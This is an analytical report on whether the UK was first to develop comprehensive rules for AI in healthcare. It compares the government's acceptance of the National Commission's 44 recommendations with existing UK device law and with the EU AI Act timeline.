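# Was the UK first with comprehensive rules for AI in healthcare?

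## Who called the UK first, and what did its government accept?

On 6 October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that had worked on them for a year. News reports that month described the UK as the first country to develop comprehensive rules in the field. The AI involved ranges from software that looks for tumours on scans to language models that draft clinic letters. Much of it falls under Britain's medical device law, which is more than two decades old and was designed for products that stay the same after they go on sale, whereas AI products often change.

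### Where the claim came from

The "first country" wording can be traced only to reporting from October 2026. No original has turned up from a minister, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices) or a named journalist.

The government itself made a weaker claim. In the MHRA's press release of 6 October, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), ministers commit the UK to developing "a world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation". The release's account of the reforms contains no claim that the UK was first. A country can lead the world in something without having been the first to do it, and "developing" implies that the UK has yet to achieve this.

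But the phrase "world-leading" spread. On the same day, Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, quoted it for pharmacists as the government's own words. By the end of the month, Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) had used it without quotation marks, as the reporter's own description.

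Two headlines come closer to the claim. *Reino Unido diseña un marco normativo inédito para vigilar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), published by the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica on 16 September, said the UK was designing an "inédito" (unprecedented) regulatory framework, three weeks before the government had given any response. *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026), published by National Health Executive in October, described recommendations as regulations. Combining an unprecedented framework with government-backed regulations gives most of the phrase "first country to develop comprehensive rules". The wording may have arisen this way, but this is a guess without documented evidence.

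British officials have claimed other firsts, which may have contributed to the idea that the UK was first with rules. On 24 June 2025 the MHRA announced that the UK was the first country to join a new international network of health regulators concerned with AI. This was true, but membership had no bearing on any country's rules. When the government launched the National Commission that September, it promised in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that British patients would be the first to benefit from new technology. That promise concerns how soon products reach patients, and a country could keep it by having very few rules.

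Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, came closer to the claim than any other official. In a September 2025 interview with Bloomberg that PYMNTS relayed, he said that "no one yet really has figured out" how to bring device regulation into the AI era. If he was right, no country had yet become the first. He did not say that the UK had, and other governments have had a year since then to act. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* summary makes a similar point more cautiously. It describes the UK as "well placed to play a leading role" in the absence of a clear global consensus, though several countries could have rules without such a consensus.

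### What a medical device is, and who checks it

A medical device is, roughly, any product other than a medicine that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A pacemaker is a medical device, and so is a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Whether device law applies to a product, and how strictly, depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer states for it.

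Tallon gave evidence on 30 June 2026 for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). Lord Winston asked him how anyone could regulate software that a radiologist plugs in and that finds prostate cancer very well, but does badly on other problems in the pelvis and is useless for breast cancer. Tallon answered that the product has to perform well for its intended use, and that a manufacturer who discovers it is good at something else must go back through the regulatory process to add that use.

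The same logic leaves much AI outside device law. Another peer asked about doctors who consult ChatGPT. Tallon replied that its maker may not sell it for diagnosis without meeting device law, but that in practice people will use general chatbots beyond their stated purpose. He said the royal colleges and the professional regulators share the job of telling them not to. He also thought that a tool that summarises a consultation, for a clinician to check and sign, was administrative and would not necessarily need to be a device.

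The law sorts the products that do count as devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and the scrutiny rises with the class. The MHRA checks medicines before sale, but not devices. Independent organisations, mostly private companies, assess the higher-risk devices (Great Britain calls them approved bodies and the EU calls them notified bodies), under a European arrangement that the UK inherited when it left the EU. Tallon put this starkly to the committee, saying that the MHRA "does not have the power to regulate medical devices". Lord Winston, who had seen radiologists' AI tools at an exhibition the day before, asked whether those tools were unregulated.

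Tallon explained that the tools would almost certainly carry a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements and which the UK also accepts. The MHRA has an inspectorate and can intervene if a device is on sale without the proper certification. It does not have the power to approve devices the way it approves drugs, but it wants that power.

### Recommendations, guidance and law

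A recommendation is not legally binding. When ministers accept one, they make a political promise that Parliament and the press can later hold them to. Until the government acts on that promise, a company can ignore the recommendation without breaking the law.

In guidance, a regulator explains how it interprets existing law and what evidence it expects. Manufacturers tend to follow guidance closely because the regulator also polices them. But a regulator cannot use guidance to give itself a new power or to impose a duty on a hospital that no statute contains.

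Binding law in the UK means Acts of Parliament and the regulations that ministers make under them, usually by statutory instrument. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* identifies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 as the main text for devices in Great Britain. Changing these regulations takes time. Tallon told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the government meant to give devices with US approval a quicker route into the UK, and that even this fairly contained reform first had to go through consultation at the World Trade Organization and then go before Parliament.

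On 6 October, the government published the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), a non-binding, 42-page policy paper. It accepts the 44 recommendations, names some delivery priorities and gives initial next steps for each.

Readers had some reason to expect more than recommendations. When the Commission was launched in 2025, Building Better Healthcare's *UK Government launches a Commission to regulate AI in the NHS* reported that it would advise the MHRA on rewriting the "regulatory rulebook", for publication in 2026. Digital Health's *Overarching AI regulation expected by mid 2026, says MHRA chief* (2025) appeared a month later, although Tallon had described a framework that the National Commission aimed to set out, and "framework" can mean either rules or a plan for rules. The report published in September 2026 made recommendations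 for a *future* framework, as its title states.

### The National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission, and the government announced it on 26 September 2025. *Reference Materials and NICE*, a British Orthopaedic Association page for surgeons, describes it as an "expert, non-statutory advisory body", which means that no Act created it and it had no powers of its own. Its job was to review the current regulations, propose a new framework, and advise the MHRA on guidance for urgent problems. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page gives the example of ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes.

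Alastair Denniston chaired it. He is a consultant ophthalmologist in the NHS and heads CERSI-AI, a UK centre for regulatory science in AI and digital health. His deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. This is why the government called it "doctor-led" in its press releases.

At launch, Building Better Healthcare reported that the commission would bring together experts from companies such as Google and Microsoft with clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. Neowin's *UK launches National Commission to accelerate NHS access to AI* lists among the core members the machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence and leaders from the Health Foundation (a British charity), the Coalition for Health AI (an American group that works on standards for medical AI) and HealthAI, the organisation behind the regulators' network that the UK had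 joined in June. The MHRA's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, released with the finished report, also mentions contributors from the United States and Singapore. Four working groups gave expert advice. Other regulators had a sub-group, which included the Health Research Authority (HRA, 2025).

The government calls this body independent, but the MHRA founded it to advise the MHRA itself, and people from companies that sell AI took part. One proposal was to give the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The advice may still be sound, and the report has an annex of declared interests, but the MHRA's enthusiasm for the recommendations is weak evidence of their merit.

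The breadth of the consultation is better evidence that the National Commission heard from people outside that circle. More than 12,000 people took part. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports in *AI in healthcare* that 761 individuals and organisations answered the formal call for evidence, so the great majority must have taken part in other ways, through large surveys, public dialogues and individual conversations. According to the firm, those who responded in writing wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul, and their central complaint was that rules made for static devices suit adaptive software badly. Denniston and Hughes write in their foreword that people argued about how the health service should use AI, but little about whether it should.

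### The 44 recommendations

The MHRA's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September 2026. The titles of its three chapters roughly show its scope, and the examples below follow the same subjects.

"Proportionate lifecycle regulation" means that the strictness of checks on a product should match its risk, and that the checks should continue after it is sold. Tallon had explained the reasoning to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June. He said regulators built their methods around products that take years to develop, are very expensive to bring to market, do the same thing before and after approval, and mostly treat common diseases. AI upsets all four assumptions. The assumption that products stay the same after approval matters most here, because a single inspection before sale is a poor guide to software whose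 performance can change afterwards.

The first recommendation covers how to decide whether an AI product is a medical device and which risk class it falls into. Another proposes staged authorisation, which would allow limited, supervised use of a tool while its developer gathers more evidence. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

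"System-wide responsibility and safe management" covers the people and organisations around the product. Tallon had previewed this too, calling it context-specific regulation. He wanted regulators to look at whether the clinician understands what the tool is for, whether the hospital can control for changes in the tool's performance, and whether the developer maintains it and reports safety problems honestly. Shared responsibility along the supply chain had also been one of the main themes in the call for evidence. The proposals include support for monitoring devices once they are in use. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, which had contributed to the work, singled out this support for praise in the Healthcare Management report.

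This second chapter gives some support to the word "comprehensive". A conventional device regulator deals mainly with manufacturers, but this chapter's title extends responsibility to the whole system. On the report's landing page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the MHRA describes the National Commission's task as advising government on a future framework for AI in healthcare.

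The remaining chapter, "Trust, transparency and predictability", concerns what patients and developers can expect. The government's commitments on this subject include telling patients when AI is used in their care and improving access to redress when care falls below the expected standard. Hughes particularly welcomed the promise of clear routes to redress, in remarks quoted in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026).

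"Accepted in full" covers promises of very different strength. The MHRA will begin consulting on classification in 2027, the government will explore pathways for staged authorisation, and the MHRA will issue draft guidance on changes to a device after approval. The only step mentioned in the MHRA's release that started that day was the opening of applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, the agency's regulatory sandbox, where developers and the regulator test products and methods together. The agency corrected its release within hours, changing the number of priority areas from nine to ten. A full roadmap for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

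### Three tests for the claim

The sentence that went round in October makes three assertions at once, and they can fail separately.

The first part of the claim is that the UK has rules, or is at least developing them. On a strict reading, a country has rules when a manufacturer or hospital can face consequences for breaking them. On a loose reading, a government is already "developing" rules once it has published and accepted a plan for them. Anyone who defends the claim has to say which reading they mean, then show which parts of the 44 recommendations already have the force of law, which need only guidance, and which need Parliament to act.

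Rules can be *comprehensive* in at least two ways. They can cover a wide range of products, whereas device law may cover a cancer detector thoroughly and a chatbot or note-taking tool not at all. They can also cover many stages of a product's use and many of the people involved. A complete set would determine which products are regulated and how strictly, how a product may change after approval, whether it may be used with patients before approval is complete, who monitors it in use, and what the hospitals and clinicians who rely on it must do. No country is likely to do all of this fully, so it is more useful to compare countries on each function separately.

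*First* is the hardest of the three to check, because it means comparing the UK with every other government by the same standard. If an accepted plan counts for the UK, other governments' plans and guidance count too, from the day they were published. If only binding law counts for the European Union or South Korea, that standard applies to the UK too, from the day its law takes effect.

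## What does UK law require today, and what must change?

The UK already has binding rules for medical AI. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to a program that analyses scans as they do to a syringe or a hip implant, and a manufacturer who breaks them can face prosecution. But the UK has no device law written with AI in mind. The 44 recommendations may lead to some, but the government's acceptance of them in October did not change the Regulations.

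### The law in force

The Regulations implemented three European directives in British law: one from 1990 on powered implants such as pacemakers, one from 1993 on medical devices in general, and one from 1998 on diagnostic tests. The EU replaced all three in 2017 with two much longer regulations. The main one applied in full from May 2021, a few months after the UK had left the single market, so Great Britain never adopted it. British device law has had several amendments since, but it is still based on the three directives.

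A company that wants to sell a diagnostic program in Great Britain must show that it meets the "essential requirements" for safety, performance and user information. For programs in the lowest risk class, the company's own declaration is usually enough. For those in higher classes, an approved body examines the evidence. The company applies the UKCA mark (the British counterpart of the CE mark), registers the device with the MHRA and, if it is based abroad, appoints a UK representative. Once the product is on sale, the company must keep collecting safety information, under duties that became stricter in June 2025.

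Nothing in that sequence is specific to AI, but in March 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, explained how the government thought it covered AI anyway. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Merron, 2025) responded to the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advised ministers on new technology. The council had worried about bias, and about algorithms that work on the patients they learned from but do worse on others. Merron answered that regulation 8 already deals with both, because a manufacturer must document that its product is safe for the people it is intended for, under normal conditions of use. The council also wanted manufacturers to explain how far users can interpret and question an algorithm's output. Merron cited the duty to follow the "state of the art", a legal term for the generally accepted way of doing something. That duty requires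 designers to take account of what the user can understand.

The 2002 Regulations contain no rule about algorithms, but their general duties still apply to AI. A company that sold a skin cancer detector for all adults would have a problem under the Regulations if the detector failed on dark skin. But general duties leave the manufacturer and the approved body to work out many details, such as how many patients a test needs, from how many hospitals, and which groups to report separately. Merron answered that the MHRA would fill these gaps with guidance, through a set of projects called the Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme.

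### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland keeps many EU rules on goods, including the 2017 medical device regulations, under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement that revised the region's trading terms after Brexit. A device sold there therefore needs the CE mark, and a UKCA mark alone is not enough.

The EU AI Act, which adds duties for many medical devices, does not automatically apply in Northern Ireland, even though the EU device regulations do. The Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that apply there, and the UK and the EU drew up that list before the AI Act existed. They can add a new EU law only if both agree in their joint committee. A company that sells the same product in Dublin and Belfast will probably build it to meet the AI Act anyway.

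All this makes it awkward to speak of "UK" rules for AI devices. If ministers rewrite the risk classes in the 2002 Regulations, the new classes will govern sales in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland will keep the EU's classes. In the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), a page for patients, clinicians and companies, the government promises "a coordinated, UK-wide approach to implementation". That is feasible for staff training or hospital governance, but checks before sale could be coordinated across the UK only if the UK government and the EU ended up with matching rules.

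### European and American approvals

Under present law, Great Britain accepts the CE mark only temporarily. A 2023 amendment to the Regulations ends acceptance by June 2028 for most devices certified under the old directives, and in June 2030 for those that meet the EU's 2017 regulations. In July 2025 the MHRA said it would consult on accepting CE-marked devices indefinitely.

Regulators call this recognition, because no British body examines the product again. Reliance is a weaker arrangement, in which a regulator makes its own decision but uses a trusted counterpart's assessment instead of repeating the work. Merron wrote in March 2025 that the MHRA was developing a framework for international reliance. Fifteen months later, Tallon said the government still meant to create the quicker route for American-approved devices. Recognition of European certificates is in force, but the American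 route was still a plan in October 2026, when a government release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), listed "expanding reliance and recognition routes" with regulators including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the agency's plans.

These policies affect whether the UK can be first with comprehensive rules, because the more foreign approvals Great Britain accepts, the less its own rules on checks before sale will matter, however modern they become. When a hospital in Leeds buys a CE-marked tool, for example, European rules decided whether the tool was good enough to sell. The MHRA can still apply British duties after sale to every device on the British market, whoever certified it, so a distinctively British framework would have to focus mainly on those duties and on the use of devices in hospitals.

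### What people thought of the rules

The National Commission ran a call for evidence for about six weeks from 19 December 2025, asking whether the current framework was sufficient in five areas. The health technology news site HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that most respondents disagreed that it was in every area: 73% on safety and performance standards, 71% on transparency, 65% on surveillance after sale, and 61% on both clinical evidence and data governance.

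The MHRA (2026) received 761 responses, 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations (the rest did not say). Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individuals. Of the organisations, 62% did not develop a healthcare AI product, and only 16% had one on the market.

Respondents chose to take part rather than being sampled, and every question was optional. People with a grievance or a product to sell had more reason than most to respond. The 73% therefore describes only the 761 respondents and is a poor guide to what the British public or the medical profession thinks. The MHRA describes its summary as neutral and descriptive, with no conclusions about how well the current system performs. Some respondents also didn't fully understand that system. Several health professionals, for example, did not realise that the Yellow Card scheme for reporting harm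 from medicines already covers devices.

The differences between groups are more informative than the headline figure, because each group had different reasons to complain. Among patients and the public, 81% found the safety and performance rules insufficient, and 46% felt this strongly. A majority of industry respondents agreed, but only 5% felt strongly. The groups disagreed on data governance, where 82% of patients and the public found the framework insufficient, while industry respondents were more likely to find it sufficient (48%) than insufficient (37%).

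People who call the framework insufficient may still find it too restrictive. When the MHRA asked how the framework affects innovation, 77% of patients and the public said it was too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents said it was somewhat or too restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards loose (52% against 37%), and healthcare providers, the organisations that buy and run these tools, leaned towards restrictive (48% against 38%). Any particular rule could therefore disappoint many of the people who support reform in general.

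The groups did share a complaint about clarity. ABHI (2026), the trade association for British health technology companies, called the UK's principles-based approach "a sound foundation" in its submission. But it objected to ambiguity about which products the rules cover, which risk class they fall into and what clinical evidence they need. It also objected that companies can hardly see enforcement. The industry had little obvious reason to ask for more definite rules unless the vagueness was costing its members money.

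The National Commission's argument is based on structural faults in the current rules and does not depend on the views of the 761 survey respondents. As HTN reports, an AI product may perform differently from one hospital to the next because its results depend on local data, workflows and staff. It also needs regular updates to stay safe, and the National Commission found that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily". Many products are sold in the lowest risk class on the manufacturer's word alone, so regulators know little about their risks or benefits.

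### Who has to act on the recommendations

The MHRA can carry out some of the recommendations without Parliament. By September 2026 it had published guidance on ambient voice technology that explains which note-taking products count as devices under present law. It can also give developers earlier access to its staff, or publish material that explains the regulatory process. The guidance it has promised on changes to AI devices belongs only partly in this group. Merron wrote in 2025 that predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified updates without a new application, had "both legislative and guidance aspects". The MHRA can explain in guidance how to write such a plan, but the Regulations determine whether the plan spares a company a fresh assessment.

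Other recommendations need secondary legislation. The National Commission wants a new definition of a medical device and a new classification system, both of which would require changes to the Regulations. Ministers can make these changes by statutory instrument under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, after a public consultation. Parliament can then accept or reject the instrument, but not amend it. Staged authorisation would probably also require changes to the Regulations, since a device must generally meet all the legal requirements before it goes on sale. So would any compulsory performance reports from manufacturers beyond their present duties. The National Commission also asked for fines on manufacturers who break the law, as part of what the MHRA called "enhanced enforcement powers" in September, and these would need legislation too.

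It is harder to find a recommendation that plainly needs a new Act of Parliament, because the 2021 Act already gives ministers wide powers over devices. But those powers may not extend beyond devices. They don't cover a chatbot with no medical purpose, and very likely don't cover a general rule on whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor pays when an AI tool contributes to harm. To legislate on questions like these, the government may need a bill, which would have to compete with other business for time in Parliament.

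Much of the package depends on the health departments and the NHS. HTN lists an "AI readiness" toolbox that hospitals could use to judge whether they are fit to deploy a product, and a shared collection of emerging practice. The Department of Health and Social Care is to bring together health organisations from all four nations to discuss redress for patients. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should state who is responsible for controlling each risk, so that frontline staff are not left responsible for all of them once a tool is in use. This work takes money and staff time, and in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland it also needs the cooperation of the devolved governments, which run their own health services.

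Denniston and Hughes seem content with a mixture of this kind. In their foreword to the MHRA summary, months before the final report, they wrote that some of the problems might be better handled through "governance, oversight or training, rather than national regulation". They may well be right, since radiographers need training, rather than a law, to learn when to distrust a program. But much of the framework would then never become law, even if the government kept every promise it made in October, so calling the result comprehensive rules means counting toolkits and training courses as rules.

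### The timetable

The MHRA release of 6 October words the government's commitments as follows:

| Subject | The release's wording | Date | What will exist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to devices after approval | "committed to issue draft guidance" | by December 2026 | a draft |
| Which products are devices, and in which class | "consulting" | 2027 | a consultation |
| Staged authorisation | "exploring" | none | unclear |
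| All 44 recommendations | roadmap "will be published" | by spring 2027 | a plan with dates and responsibilities |
| AI Airlock, third phase | "opening the call for applications" | first developers chosen in November 2026 | test results to inform later guidance |

None of these steps produces binding law. There was no sign of the draft guidance in early December, though the deadline had not yet passed. The MHRA will presumably collect comments on the draft before it issues a final version.

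The last round of device reform gives some idea of how long law might take after that. The MHRA consulted in 2021, and the government responded in June 2022 with plans that included a chapter on software and AI. Merron reported in March 2025 that the rules on surveillance after sale would take effect that June. Those rules were among the less contested parts of the programme, yet they took more than three and a half years from consultation to law. The rules on checks before sale have taken longer. Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026), a news item from a recruitment firm that serves the industry, shows that the MHRA was still consulting on draft regulations for Great Britain in May 2026, with responses due on 19 June. If a consultation in 2027 leads to new classes at the pace of the surveillance rules, they will apply from about 2031. Ministers could go faster,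 particularly if they can add AI provisions to regulations that officials have already drafted.

The MHRA is working to a similar timescale. RAPS's *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era* describes the agency's new strategy, which sets out commitments through 2030. By then, according to the October release, the agency hopes to deliver "a global standard for safe and agile regulation" of medical technology and AI. Jessica Paulsen, its deputy director for AI and software, was due to present this agenda to American device companies when she said, "In the UK we are moving from policy into practice." Her example was the AI Airlock, which is a testing programme rather than a law.

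On 2 December the government opened a consultation, unrelated to AI, on making manufacturers give earlier warning of medical device shortages in Great Britain. The Department of Health and Social Care titled its press release *New rules to tackle medical device shortages* (2026), although it is still "seeking views" on the plans. Since officials call a proposal "new rules" in their own headlines, it is not surprising that reporters did the same in October.

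### What became of the last acceptance

The government had accepted recommendations on this subject before. The Regulatory Horizons Council published its report on AI as a medical device in November 2022, but ministers did not reply until March 2025, when Merron accepted all 15 recommendations, five of them only "in principle".

The council had asked for a public register of every AI device on the market, with a plain English summary of what each is for. Merron accepted this in principle but said the government was "unable to implement it in full at this time". The MHRA keeps a public database where anyone can look up a device's maker and risk class, but she had no plans to make manufacturers publish the intended purpose. The council had also wanted hospitals and manufacturers to agree before deployment on how to monitor a tool, with a "plan B" in case it had to be withdrawn. She supported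 the aim but thought such agreements belonged in procurement rather than device law.

Progress on the ten recommendations that Merron accepted outright has been mixed. The surveillance duties took effect in June 2025, as she had said they would, although that reform was under way before she wrote and would surely have happened without the council. The AI Airlock continued after its pilot and has now reached a third phase. The council also wanted promising products to reach patients sooner, with more of the evidence gathered after deployment. Merron accepted this early access recommendation in March 2025, pointing to a pilot scheme for innovative devices that had been running since 2023. Nineteen months later, the government accepted much the same idea from the National Commission, now called staged authorisation, and said it was "exploring" it.

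Several other ideas have also returned. Merron mentioned change control plans as a tool that the MHRA had already outlined, and draft guidance on device changes is now due in December 2026. The contracts that the National Commission wants between hospitals and manufacturers closely resemble the council's "plan B" agreements. The government's view of existing regulations has changed, however. In 2025 Merron agreed that the framework should be "legislatively light" and said that existing regulations covered the main risks of AI appropriately. In 2026 the government accepted a report that describes the same regulations as a poor fit for products that change, and recommends new definitions, new classes and fines.

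A single precedent is limited evidence, and the National Commission consulted far more widely than the council did. The government also answered the Commission within a month and attached some dates. Even so, the record suggests that accepted recommendations tend to stay on the agenda, but that acceptance is a weak guide to when they become law. Acceptance also lasts only as long as ministers want it to, and the Starmer government, for which Merron wrote, left office in 2026. Accepting all 44 recommendations "in full" sounds firmer than the earlier response, which accepted ten and another five "in principle", but it makes it harder to see where the government has doubts. The roadmap in spring 2027 will be the first real chance to find out where those doubts lie.

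### Staff and money

The council first recommended a long-term funding commitment so that the MHRA could build and run a proper framework for AI devices. Merron accepted this recommendation, like four others, only in principle. She said the Department of Health and Social Care pays for most of the agency's work on devices and fees cover the rest, but she promised no new money. She accepted the council's request for more regulators trained in AI, and said the MHRA was expanding its capacity "within existing resources".

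The AI Airlock began with £1 million that the NHS AI Lab gave the MHRA in October 2023. According to the MHRA, the programme now has three further years of government funding, and the agency's strategy includes a new Centre for AI and Digital Health. The October release mentions partnerships with NHS London and a large hospital trust in Manchester. These are signs of growth, but mostly in research and testing. A regulator has to deal with every product on the market, and a sandbox works closely with only a few at a time.

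The reforms will add to the workload. If the 2027 consultation leads ministers to move many self-declared products into higher classes, each of those products will need an outside assessment, and approved bodies will have to find people who can assess software. In 2025, Merron was already inviting more organisations to apply to become approved bodies. If the MHRA gained the approval power that Tallon wants, some of this work would move to the agency, whose device budget comes mainly from the health department.

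## Which countries already had laws covering AI in healthcare?

By 6 October 2026, the UK, the EU, the United States, South Korea, Japan, China, Singapore, Canada and Australia all had binding medical device laws that covered AI products with a medical purpose. Having such a law therefore doesn't make any of them the first. To address AI specifically, the EU and South Korea have passed legislation, the United States relies mainly on guidance from its device regulator, and the others mostly combine general law with guidance.

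A law can be adopted years before anyone has to obey it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, for example, but the parts that matter most for medical devices will not apply until 2028.

### Two EU laws for one device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) has applied since May 2021, and a related regulation on diagnostic tests has applied since May 2022. MedTech Dive reports that makers of some older products have until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the risk class. Both regulations bind companies directly, without the need for national laws to implement them.

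The Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and its developer to follow the state of the art in areas such as testing and information security. But the Regulation never mentions AI and, like the British Regulations, relies on general duties.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI in all sectors, from recruitment software to cancer detectors, and places its heaviest duties on systems classified as high-risk. Manufacturers of medical devices that use high-risk AI must comply with both the Act and EU medical device law.

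An annex to the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections, which largely determine how the Act affects a product. For products under Section A laws, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU adds similar requirements to the product law over time. Medical devices are in Section A, and manufacturers have spent much of 2026 trying to have them removed from it.

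VPH Institute's *News from the Medical Device Coordination Group* summarises the two conditions that make a device a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act: the AI must be the device itself or a safety component of it, and device law must require an outside assessment. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide for manufacturers, explains that most AI devices that need a notified body meet this test, and that their risk class under device law stays the same. A tool of moderate risk under device law can therefore be "high-risk" under the AI Act.

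This reading comes from guidance that the EU's device regulators and its AI Board issued jointly as a set of answers. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it on 19 June 2025. The guidance, MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law.

### What the AI Act adds

The manufacturer of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The manufacturer has to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures chosen beforehand. Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the product is for, and the manufacturer must examine it for bias.

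The system must also keep automatic logs so that an investigator can later trace what it did. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and in what circumstances it may fail. The manufacturer must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Organisations that use the system, including hospitals, also have duties under the Act.

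The duty on data is the clearest example of how the AI Act differs from British law. Under the Act, training a skin cancer detector on photographs of mostly pale skin could be a breach even before the detector misdiagnoses anyone, whereas under British law someone first has to discover that it fails on dark skin. The Act does not specify how many photographs would be enough. European standards bodies are supposed to settle such details, but their work is late.

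In *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the certification organisation NSF lists monitoring after sale among the Act's other additions for devices. It also points out that manufacturers can build all these duties into the processes they already run under device law. A company can therefore keep one quality system and one technical file, and the same notified body can check both sets of requirements.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

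None of these high-risk duties applied to device manufacturers on 6 October 2026. Under the original AI Act, they were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the EU postponed that date to 2 August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which took effect on 27 July. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old timetable would have made compliance much more expensive.

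A few health uses of AI count as high-risk even if the product is not a medical device, such as systems that triage emergency patients or decide who is eligible for public healthcare. The high-risk rules apply to these uses from 2 December 2027.

Many products already on sale will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may well include public hospitals. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to start selling products before August 2028 and then avoid large updates, even useful ones.

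The duties may also become lighter before they start. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it can limit because another product law already gives equal or better protection. For example, the Commission might decide that the risk management required by device law is sufficient. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the two sets of duties.

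Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess medical devices may check compliance with the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This temporary power expires in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so the bodies will need a separate designation by then.

Parts of the EU's AI Act applied on 6 October 2026. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. So has a duty on organisations to promote understanding of AI among their staff, though the Omnibus softened it. Since August 2026, providers have generally had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters for chatbots that patients use. But the EU had suspended the Act's main protections for AI devices before they took effect.

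The UK could still enforce AI-specific duties on device manufacturers before the EU does, if its own are in force before August 2028. Ministers would have to consult in 2027 and legislate within about a year, much faster than in the last device reform. The UK cannot be the first to adopt such duties, because the EU did so in 2024.

At least one EU member state has also legislated on the use of AI in care. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, gives patients a right to know when AI is used in their treatment and reserves clinical decisions for doctors. The British government accepted similar ideas as recommendations a year later.

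### Should devices leave the AI Act's main list?

The European Commission proposed a reform of device law on 16 December 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The reform is meant to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Most of the proposal doesn't concern AI, but Article 4 would move both device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's list to Section B. AI devices would still count as high-risk, but the duties on data, logs and human oversight would no longer apply to them directly.

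Parliament tried to make this change sooner, through the Digital Omnibus. On 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move devices to Section B, Medical Device Network reports. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the two sets of rules in parallel, and it won, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association. MedTech Europe now regards the device reform as the "critical vehicle" for its complaints. Machinery was moved to Section B, and the law firm Morgan Lewis called the contrast with medical devices unfortunate in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

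The case for the move is that manufacturers would have a single set of rules in one place. Another law firm's analysis, Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, describes the reform as making device law the primary framework. Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation, told Medical Device Network that he welcomed the idea but did not know when or whether it would happen. He expected a "disorderly transition" before anyone saw the benefits.

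The argument against the reform is that the AI duties might be lost. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The German Medical Association (2026) wants a similar guarantee for patients. In its July 2026 position paper, it asks legislators either to delete Article 4 or to copy into device law both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the Act's duties for organisations that use AI. This seems a reasonable test of whether the reform is simplification or deregulation, since a company that accepts the duties should not mind which law contains them.

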